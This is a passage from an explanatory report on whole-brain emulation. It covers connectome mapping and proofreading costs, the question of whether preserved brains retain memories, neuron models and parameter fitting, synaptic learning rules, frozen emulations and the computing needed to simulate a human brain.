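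Expansion microscopy can record many of these molecules, but it introduces errors. Uneven swelling distorts shapes and distances. If a label fails to reach a synapse, the synapse looks the same as one that lacks the protein. Each additional round of staining also adds imaging time.

### Alignment and automatic tracing

Before tracing can start, software has to line up each image with its neighbours, correcting for stretching, folds and small movements of the sample. Misalignment is one of the main causes of tracing errors, because an axon seems to jump sideways between images and the software follows the wrong one. The best recent methods leave about 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. At that rate, an axon that crosses 50,000 images would pass through about 30 misaligned pairs, although many of the misalignments would be too slight to break the trace.

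The tracing software is a neural network trained on examples marked by hand. One common type starts from a point inside a neuron and fills outwards until it reaches the cell membrane, like the fill tool in a drawing program. Other networks detect synapses. The result is a complete draft of the wiring, with two typical kinds of error.

In a split error, the software breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map contains a neuron that stops too soon and an orphan fragment whose synapses belong to no known cell. In a merge error, it joins parts of two neurons, so signals arriving at one seem to come out of the other. Some merges are easy to spot because they produce a neuron with two cell bodies, but when a loose piece of axon is attached to the wrong cell, the result may look normal.

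### Proofreading

People then check and correct the draft. This took 44 person-years for the male fly map, according to RedState. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the map's 166,700 neurons.

Mammalian neurons are much harder to proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues give an estimate of about 40 hours to proofread just the local axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common but difficult type, in the mouse cortex. Experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron for a sample of human cortex. The human figure is probably lower because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and contained a small part of each cell. Even at 3.5 hours each, proofreading the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years.

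The report's cost estimates for mice are not very consistent. At 40 hours per neuron and $10 an hour, proofreading would cost $400 per neuron, or $28 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. But the report's estimate for proofreading a whole mouse brain is upwards of $1 billion, or only about $14 per neuron. The $28 billion is too high because most neurons are easier to proofread than pyramidal cells, but $1 billion looks optimistic without better software.

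Proofreading software is improving quickly. Januszewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. It generates many ways of assembling the fragments into neurons, and a second model with a wider view identifies which assemblies have plausible shapes. An 84-fold gain would cut the time to proofread a mouse neuron from 40 hours to about half an hour, the same as for a fly neuron, but a human brain would still take nearly 2 million person-years. Because the system favours plausible shapes, it might also wrongly change neurons that really are unusual, and some of those oddities could be part of what makes one brain different from another.

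Another approach is to give each neuron a molecular barcode, so that software can match two fragments with the same code across a gap. The research organisation E11 Bio used viruses to make mouse neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 262,144 combinations, so many neurons in a whole mouse brain would share a code. The software would therefore still need the fragments' locations to match them. The viruses also have to reach nearly every neuron while the animal is alive, but a good virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. Emulating a human this way would require infecting a living person's brain before the scan.

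### Which brains researchers have mapped

| Animal | Largest synapse-level scan | Neurons in it | State of the tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets from different worms |
| Fruit fly, female | Whole brain | 139,255 | Proofread |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Proofread |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | About 100,000 | Traced by software, proofreading unfinished |
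| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex | About 120,000 | Just over 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex | About 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The first worm map took 15 years. Gerry Rubin, a senior author on the male fly study, was a student in the laboratory that made it. He told International Business Times that in 1971 the team hoped to use computer vision. After about two years the team realised its computers were far too weak, and traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured pens instead. The map published in 1986 combined several worms, so it did not describe any actual animal. Later work found that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so an emulation of an individual needs a map of that individual, even in an animal known for its uniformity.

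Proofreading of the female fly's brain began in 2019 on FlyWire, an online platform, and the main paper appeared in October 2024. A preprint on the male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), followed. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the finished map on 3 September 2026. Google, Janelia Research Campus and other institutions collaborated on the work, and seven electron microscopes ran for over a year to produce the images.

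Janelia Research Campus describes its *Male CNS Connectome* as the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can trace the path down from the brain in the same animal. This makes it especially useful for emulation, because anyone modeling the brain alone has to guess how its signals would move the legs and wings.

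News reports differ on the number of connections in the male map. RedState gives 124.2 million proofread connections, and International Business Times gives more than 300 million. The two figures may be counts of different things, but anyone using synapse counts to set connection strengths in a model would need to know which is right.

The zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article about the male fly, describes the fish map as still under construction. The researchers making it are combining wiring with molecular cell types and recordings of neural activity.

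The mouse and human samples are tiny. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is 0.2% of it. An average human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is about 0.00008% of it. For the human sample, Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in one place, which is about right, and 0.000001% in another, which is some 80 times too low.

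Small blocks also cut off most of the neurons that pass through them. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports the longest brain cell ever measured in a mouse, and a cubic millimetre could contain only a short piece of such a cell. Two large projects are therefore aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain.

Other mouse work in 2026 covered larger areas in less detail. Technology Networks' *Researchers Map the Location of More Than 10 Million Cells* describes whole-brain maps of the cells that make myelin, the insulation around axons. A team at Johns Hopkins made the maps by removing fat from the tissue, scanning it with a fast light microscope and using machine learning to find the cells. 刘 (2026) reports in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* that Swiss and American researchers used 547 tracing experiments to divide the mouse's motor cortex into 16 areas according to where they send their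 signals. Neither kind of map shows individual synapses, but an emulation could use the myelin maps for signal speed and the motor cortex map to check long-distance wiring.

### Cost per neuron and the volume of data

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per checked neuron has fallen from about $16,500 (in 2025 money) for the original worm map to roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At those prices, the worm map cost about $5 million, and a fish map would cost about $10 million but cover more than 300 times as many neurons.

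At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Both figures could easily be too high or too low. Mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled than those of a young fish, which raises the cost, but better tracing software lowers it.

The images also require a lot of storage. At 10 nanometres in each direction, a cubic millimetre contains a million billion voxels. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain takes 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain takes 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on its size, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The human sample supports this estimate, since its 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data scale up to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

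One estimate puts the world's total storage capacity in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes, so a single uncompressed human scan would fill an eighth of it or more. But one compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing. That would reduce a human scan to around 20 exabytes, which is very large but conceivable. Researchers could shrink it further by keeping only the traced wiring, but then they couldn't go back to the images if they later found that some discarded detail mattered.

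### Scaling a mouse scan up to a human

Imaging would have to improve greatly to make scanning a human brain practical. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years, though nobody has done this. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so by a rough calculation, scanning one at the same rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

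The estimate of 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain assumes that each microscope images 200 million voxels a second, day and night. That is the top of the realistic range, and at 100 million the total for a human brain doubles to about 380,000 microscope-years. Actual plans are slower still. One of the projects aiming to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain intends to use two microscopes over five years. The report scales this up to 40 to 50 microscopes for a whole mouse brain in the same time, but the whole brain has fifty times the volume, so it should need 100. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 500 microscope-years and a human brain 1.2 million, although the project's five years presumably include a lot of work besides imaging.

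Imaging a human brain within five years would take about 38,000 of these microscopes, using the most favourable figure. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $19 billion to $380 billion to buy and about as much again to maintain.

Expansion microscopy looks worse at first. LICONN, one such method, imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running all year would image 1.35 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years.

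But LICONN used a standard microscope that nobody had optimised for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, images expanded tissue at 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as fast as LICONN, but its resolution is much too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. About 3,200 microscopes could do that in five years. At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost less than $1 billion.

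This comparison favours expansion microscopy in two ways. LICONN's voxels are deeper than the 10-nanometre cubes in the electron microscopy estimate, and using the same cubes for both would raise the 16,000 to about 40,000. The speeds also aren't directly comparable. The fastest electron microscopes can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million after downtime and sample changes. If expansion microscopes lost the same proportion of their speed, they would no longer be faster. Their much lower purchase price is the better reason to prefer them.

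None of these figures includes staff, chemicals, storage or proofreading.

### Whether a preserved brain holds its memories

Preserving, imaging and tracing a brain would not help predict a particular person if the fixed tissue had lost that person's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. During some operations, surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain goes electrically silent, yet the patient's memories survive. Something in the brain's structure must hold them, but neuroscientists don't agree on what.

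Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 specialized in the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But when asked what a scan would have to measure to recover a memory, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Both answers can be right if synaptic strength can be determined only from the molecules, in which case electron microscopy alone may not be enough.

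For the central question, respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists were more doubtful, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, although there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance.

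The survey's next question was about a whole-brain emulation that accurately reproduces the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. This should be much harder than recovering one or two memories, yet the median answer was almost the same, at 40%. Perhaps many respondents thought the structure holds either everything or nothing useful. They may also have lacked precise views on such an unusual question, and some described their answers as "wild speculation".

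Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the invitation. The invitation mentioned memory but not the specific questions, which should have limited how many brain-preservation enthusiasts took part. One of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. The questions also assumed perfect preservation, so the 41% is too optimistic for a brain that went without blood for hours before fixation.

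When the question added detailed electrical recordings from the same animal's brain cells, respondents' median probability of a successful emulation rose from 40% to 62%. Nobody can make those recordings after death, so 40% is the relevant figure for people whose brains are already in storage.

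## Turning a wiring map into a working model

Before a computer can run even a finished wiring map, modellers must choose equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs, then find the right values in those equations for each cell and synapse. If the emulation is meant to learn, they also need rules for how those values change with experience.

### How much detail to put in a neuron

As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), most simulations based on a connectome use a point neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming current raises the neuron's voltage, a leak pulls it back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The model leaves out the cell's shape and the proteins that produce the spike. It can still be a good approximation, and *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* calls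 it a useful description of neurons in the cortex, in living animals and in laboratory preparations.

Some real neurons fire in rapid bursts, which the basic model can't reproduce. The Izhikevich model can, because it adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after each spike and has four adjustable parameters. But it reproduces the firing patterns without representing what causes them.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, does represent the causes of a spike. It has separate equations for different ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. The channels open and close as the voltage changes, and together they produce the spike, so modellers don't have to add a rule for firing.

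Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels. A dendrite can then produce a local spike when several inputs arrive together, which a point neuron cannot do. Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough to capture how the dendrites interact with the cell body.

At the finest scale, researchers can simulate a channel atom by atom. These simulations usually cover nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, while a channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open or close. Nobody could simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. The more likely use of atomic simulations is to supply numbers for simpler models.

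More detail doesn't always make a model more accurate. A neuron model with a hundred compartments has far more unknown parameters than a point neuron, and if modellers have to guess most of them, the simpler model may do better. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that only experiments can settle how much detail is enough.

### One neuron from rest to spike

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only one equation and a rule for firing:

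τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + RI

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. V<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage the cell settles at without any input. I is the current flowing in, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The time constant τ (tau) determines how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, V<sub>th</sub>, the neuron fires and V drops to a reset value, V<sub>reset</sub>.

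A model neuron might rest and reset at −70 millivolts (mV) and fire at −50 mV, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megaohms. These round numbers are realistic for a cell in the cortex. A steady current of 0.25 nanoamps would raise the voltage by RI = 25 mV, to −45 mV, if the neuron never fired.

At the start V equals V<sub>rest</sub>, so there is no leak and the voltage rises at 25/20 = 1.25 mV per millisecond. The leak then grows and slows the rise. The voltage reaches −60.2 mV after 10 milliseconds, −54.2 mV after 20 and −50.6 mV after 30. It crosses the threshold at 32.2 milliseconds, and the neuron fires and resets. If the current stays the same, the neuron fires about 31 times a second.

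The firing rate is very sensitive to the current. At 0.18 nanoamps the voltage settles at −52 mV and the neuron never fires. Increasing the current by 20%, to 0.30 nanoamps, raises the firing rate by nearly half, to about 46 times a second. In a brain the current comes from synapses, and a modeller who underestimates their strength by 30% could silence an active neuron. Every neuron that receives its signals would then get the wrong input too.

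### What the wiring map leaves out

None of the electrical values in this example comes from a wiring map. A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and sometimes whether those synapses excite or inhibit. According to Mineault, it lacks information such as the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Models can reproduce some behaviour without these. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a fly model that produced some simple, recognisable behaviour even though every neuron had the same parameters. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. But Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of what the brain does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The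 same shortcut may therefore work much less well for a human brain.

| Missing detail | What it affects | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | The size of each push | Synapse size reliably predicts it in one part of the mouse cortex |
| Excitation or inhibition | The direction of each push | Gene activity helps, but some neurons release both kinds of transmitter |
| Delay | When each push arrives | Modellers often use one value for the whole brain |
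| Receptors and ion channels | How a cell responds, and whether it fires in bursts | They matter, but different mixtures of channels can produce similar spikes |
| Neuromodulators | How whole circuits behave | They have large effects, and few models include them |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Neurons' activity, to some extent | Their importance is still unclear |

Holler and colleagues found the link between synapse size and strength in 2021 by combining electrical recordings with images of the same synapses. This result is encouraging because electron microscopes can measure size. If similar relationships hold elsewhere in the brain, modellers could estimate many synaptic strengths from a scan.

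Neuromodulators are a much bigger problem. Even the worm *C. elegans* has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. Researchers have found 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor that responds to it, with some peptides and some receptors appearing in several pairs. For living brains in general, Zanichelli and colleagues count working fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, so researchers can't yet watch most of this signalling.

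### Mandelbaum's objection to copying the wiring

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that these omissions refute the idea that wiring alone determines a mind. If it did, changes that left the wiring intact would have no psychological effect. But neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, though the connectome doesn't include them. Mandelbaum also quotes Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, two neuroscientists who support connectome research but accept that drugs can quickly cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome.

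Mandelbaum then extends the argument to consciousness. According to functionalism, a state counts as a belief or a pain because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Some theories of consciousness fit this view. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious if many other mental processes can use it, and software could have states like that. The biological theory holds instead that consciousness depends on the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility. If it is true, software might copy everything the brain does without being conscious.

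Mandelbaum thinks this could also stop an emulation from being useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and therefore no reason to do anything. On some theories, it couldn't have beliefs either.

A functionalist can reply that function is still what matters, but at a level below the neuron. Mandelbaum calls this view subneural functionalism. It requires an emulation to copy what neurons, receptors and signalling molecules do. Mandelbaum accepts that this may be the functionalist's best answer, but thinks it ruins the case for emulation. The finer the detail required, the more researchers must measure and understand, and copying a brain molecule by molecule is hopeless for the foreseeable future.

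The argument from chemistry shows that wiring alone is not enough for an emulation, but an emulation may not need to track every molecule. A modeller could represent the dopamine in a small region as a single changing number that shifts the firing threshold of every neuron with the right receptor. This would not require the position of each dopamine molecule, but it would require a map of the receptors, which expansion microscopy can partly supply. Nobody knows whether such a rough model would be accurate enough, and this question is a version of the scale-separation problem.

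The argument from consciousness is a weaker objection to prediction. If the model neurons fired just as the original's would have, the emulation would send the same signals to its virtual muscles, and would speak and act like the original whether or not it felt anything. An emulation that sat idle would have to differ from the original in its neural activity, and researchers could in principle detect that difference and try to correct it.

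### Fitting the missing numbers

To find values the map doesn't supply, modellers adjust the model until its activity matches recordings from a real brain. They used to do this by hand. Many now use genetic algorithms, which test a large number of variants, keep the best and alter them slightly for the next round. Others use gradient descent, the method that trains most modern AI systems. It calculates how to change each value to reduce the mismatch. For a single cell, the best data come from patch clamping, in which an experimenter seals a fine glass pipette against the membrane and measures the current directly.

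A model can match recordings well and still have the wrong parameter values. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) describes this problem for a single neuron. Different densities of ion channels can produce very similar spikes, so researchers can't tell from the spikes alone which densities the real cell has.

Connected neurons have the same problem. Suppose light excites two neurons, A and B, and A also excites B. In the light, A fires 10 times a second and B fires 20 times a second. Some of B's activity comes directly from the light and some comes through A, but the recording doesn't show how much. Three models that fit it equally well are:

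| Model | B's spikes per second directly from light | B's extra spikes for each spike in A | B's total in the light | B's total in the dark if A fires 10 times a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 20 | 15 |

A longer recording might not help. If a brighter light increases all the recorded activity in proportion, the three models will still make the same predictions. They would also pass a test on held-back recordings if the animal was still only looking at lights. Their predictions differ only when something else, such as a sound, makes A fire. An emulation fitted this way could do well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones, where a prediction would be most valuable.

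A wiring map narrows the choice of models. If it showed no connection from A to B, it would rule out all three. But here both routes exist, and we can't tell from the map how strong each one is.

Modellers can also fit a network to a task instead of to recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) started with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown parameters so that the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. But only some of the trained networks reproduced the known behaviour of the fly's motion-detecting cells, although all had the same wiring and task. The method also requires knowing what a circuit is for, so that modellers can specify a training task. This is easy for motion detection, but nobody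 could do it for most of the human cortex.

### How many neurons researchers need to record

As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing the individual cells. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In mice, researchers had recorded about a million neurons at once, or just over 1% of the brain.

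These recordings also miss a lot of what happens in each cell. Most use calcium imaging, in which an engineered protein glows when calcium enters a firing neuron. One common version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to fade by half. The neuron in the worked example fires every 32 milliseconds, so its spikes would blur into a fairly steady glow. The microscopes are often slower still, taking between 1 and 30 images a second. Electrodes can time each spike precisely but usually cover only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, which detects changes in the membrane's voltage directly, has reached tens of thousands of cells in larval zebrafish, but it needs so much light that sessions usually last only minutes before the cells are damaged.

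The prospects are much worse for humans. Researchers can record single neurons only in patients and only in tiny parts of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think single-neuron recordings of the whole human brain will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons.

A wiring map could make up for some of the missing recordings. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network represented the brain. They gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responded to its inputs. They then fitted the student to recordings of some of the teacher's neurons and checked how well it predicted the activity of the rest.

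The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, even from recordings of only a small number of cells. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension, and recording one of them reveals a great deal about the rest. Students without the wiring failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also used real fly wiring for two of the teachers, one based on a circuit for movement in the larva and the other on a circuit for the adult's sense of direction.

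This is some of the best evidence that a connectome is worth its cost, because it suggests that a human emulation might not need recordings of billions of neurons. But the student had perfect wiring and the right kind of equations, and a brain modeller would have neither. Doing better than chance is also a much lower standard than predicting what a person will say.

Mammalian brain activity may also be very high-dimensional. In recordings from about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, dimensionality rose steadily with the number of neurons and showed no sign of a limit. About half of the variation lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. A small recording might therefore be enough to predict broad patterns linked to movement but leave the other half of the activity unknown.

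Another approach is to combine recordings from several animals. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) describes NeuroPaint, a method that learns from mice whose recordings cover different but overlapping brain areas, then infers activity in the areas that weren't recorded in each mouse. But it works with patterns of activity in whole areas and relies on mice being broadly alike, so it is more useful for modeling a generic mouse than for copying what is unusual about a particular one.

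### Why stimulating neurons reveals more than watching them

An experimenter could distinguish the three two-neuron models by making A fire in the dark and counting B's spikes. Optogenetics makes this possible by genetically modifying neurons to produce light-sensitive proteins, so that researchers can use light to switch chosen cells on or off. Because the experimenter decides when A fires, A's activity is no longer tied to whatever else usually happens at the same time.

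Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They held 113 worms still and activated one neuron at a time for up to half a second, with 30 seconds between stimulations, while imaging calcium in the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6% of those measured, met their strict standard for a reliable connection, which could be direct or run through other neurons.

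They then compared the measurements with a model based on the worm's wiring. The model took the strengths of connections from the connectome and used gene activity to estimate whether each one excited or inhibited. Pairs of neurons that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but its predictions were poor overall. Its R² score was below zero, which means it did worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

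The wrong strengths and signs explained part of the failure. When Randi and colleagues fitted these to the measurements without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. Neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing peptides and other chemicals into the surrounding fluid. When the team tested mutant worms with a defect in this signalling, the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. In normal worms, some of these chemical signals acted in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection.

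So a good wiring map can miss some fast signals, and no adjustment of synaptic strengths will restore them. The fit was still poor in the mutants, so the model must have had other faults too, perhaps in its simple assumptions about timing. The experiment was also limited because the worms couldn't move, their genetic changes made them less active than normal, and the same stimulation often produced different responses across trials and animals. But the atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring-based models did, which is good evidence that it captured something real. Mammals also have the machinery for signalling outside synapses, so a human emulation can't safely leave it out.

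Modellers can repeat such an experiment in software. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulated a model's neurons one at a time and compared the results with the worm measurements. This test is demanding because a connection that excites in the model but inhibits in the worm will push the response in the wrong direction.

Stimulating every neuron one at a time would take too long in a large brain. At one neuron every 30 seconds, one pass through a fly's brain would take about 48 days, and a mouse's about 67 years. Activating many neurons together would save time but make the results harder to interpret. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, and using those relationships to estimate the missing numbers in mammals. This seems the most practical plan, but it could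 fail if the relationships are different in mammals.

### How synapses change with experience

Recording or stimulating neurons for a few seconds can reveal their forward dynamics, but update rules work over minutes to years.

Some changes at synapses are quick enough to count as forward dynamics. A synapse that has just been active may have a weaker or stronger effect for a few seconds. The Tsodyks–Markram model explains the weakening by giving each synapse a limited stock of resources, which recovers after spikes use it up. The model is simple and fits experimental data well.

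Changes that last for hours or days are harder to model. One common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one (say, 10 milliseconds) and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. The basic version can't account for some effects of bursts and of how often the neurons fire. Rules that strengthen a synapse when both its neurons are active can also keep strengthening it without limit, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire after the sending one, which strengthens the synapse again, so modellers have to add something to stop this.

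Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new branches and synapses and lose old ones. To reproduce these changes, an emulation has to alter its wiring map, so it needs rules for where new connections form and which ones disappear.

To learn an update rule, researchers would ideally measure a synapse, record the activity around it and measure the same synapse again later. Electron and expansion microscopy can't take the second measurement, because preparing the tissue kills it. Scanning a second animal can't replace that measurement, since some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms. Comparing many trained and untrained animals could show that training tends to add synapses in some region, but not what happened at any particular synapse. Some microscopes can image the same neurons repeatedly in a living animal, but only near the surface, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that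 reliably tracking these structural changes is still largely impossible.

One proposal is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in known patterns and preserve different samples after a minute, an hour or a day. Researchers could then measure the molecules in each sample and build a large set of examples linking a neuron's inputs to its later state. The approach is direct and would work with human cells. But neurons in a dish aren't exposed to sleep, stress or the normal flow of hormones, all of which affect learning, so rules that work for them may fail in a brain.

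Researchers could also simulate the chemistry of a synapse and derive the rules from that. Simulations of every atom can't do this alone, because they can cover only a few microseconds, and an hour is about a billion times longer. Researchers would need a coarser model that tracked the number of molecules of each kind, and would have to check it against real synapses.

Brain scans of living people are safer but much too coarse to identify the rules for individual synapses. A cubic millimetre in a functional MRI scan, which measures changes in blood oxygen, combines the effects of tens of thousands of neurons, so many different rules could produce the same scan.

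Researchers might not have to repeat this work for every person. If people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of their update rules, one good set of rules could serve many emulations. But genes and drugs can affect how a person learns, so an emulation with standard rules might start out much like the original person and then develop differently.

Small errors in the rules could also build up. Suppose a memory depends on a synapse that stays at a constant strength in the real brain, but the model weakens it by 1% a day. After a week the synapse would still have 93% of its strength, and the error might be hard to notice, but after a year it would have less than 3%.

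### What a frozen emulation could do

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave out long-term changes and accept a frozen emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues do this in both model designs they use to estimate computing needs.

A frozen emulation could still use whatever its original had learned, if the scan and the model captured it. It might recognise an old friend, speak its native language or describe a childhood holiday. It could also keep a question in mind while answering, because ongoing activity and short-term changes at synapses can hold information for a few seconds. People might therefore not notice anything wrong in a brief conversation.

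In a long conversation, the emulation would forget how the conversation began. It couldn't learn a new name or improve at a task with practice. This is worse than most cases of severe amnesia, since people who can't form new memories of events can often still learn new skills. Written notes would help a little, but the emulation could forget the first page of a long document before it reached the last.

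The lack of memory would help researchers estimate what the original would have said. This takes many runs, and they could start each one from the same state, without earlier answers influencing later ones. A frozen emulation would be much less useful for forecasting events over several years. A person can learn from wrong forecasts and adjust later ones, but the emulation would forget the correction and could easily repeat the mistake.

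## Running a human brain in software: computing, cost and arrival date

A finished model of a human brain would still need a computer that can hold it and run it at a useful speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for two versions. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The detailed one gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, so they can weaken briefly after use. Both versions are frozen and leave out neuromodulators and glia, so even the estimate for the detailed one is not an upper limit on the computing needed.

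### Counting the operations

The detailed version recalculates everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times for each second of brain time. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, breaks the total down as follows:

| Part | Number in a human brain | Operations a second for each | Total operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
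| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. Updating a synapse takes only eight operations per step, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

Computing on this scale is often measured in H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia makes and many AI companies use. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on AI work because it has special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. A brain simulation can't use those circuits, since its connections are sparse and irregular, so it gets only 67 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a simulation that needs 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second would take about 209,000 GPUs.

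Zanichelli and colleagues used the higher speed when they compared their total with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs built by the company xAI. At that speed, Colossus appeared to have several times as many GPUs as needed, but at the speed a brain model could actually use, it had fewer than half.

However, most of these operations are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates happen when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so a program can wait for the next spike and then calculate the current state. In this method, called event-driven simulation, each update is more complicated and takes about 100 operations, but a synapse that receives one spike a second needs only 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

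The total for the whole brain falls by a factor of only 44, not 800, from 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, because the program still has to calculate each neuron's voltage at every step. Neurons now account for about 95% of the total. Sending spikes between chips adds delays, so djbinder expects a real saving of 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the advantage shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

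Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the work, but storing numbers with half the precision roughly halves it. This leaves between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. About 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for the middle of that range.

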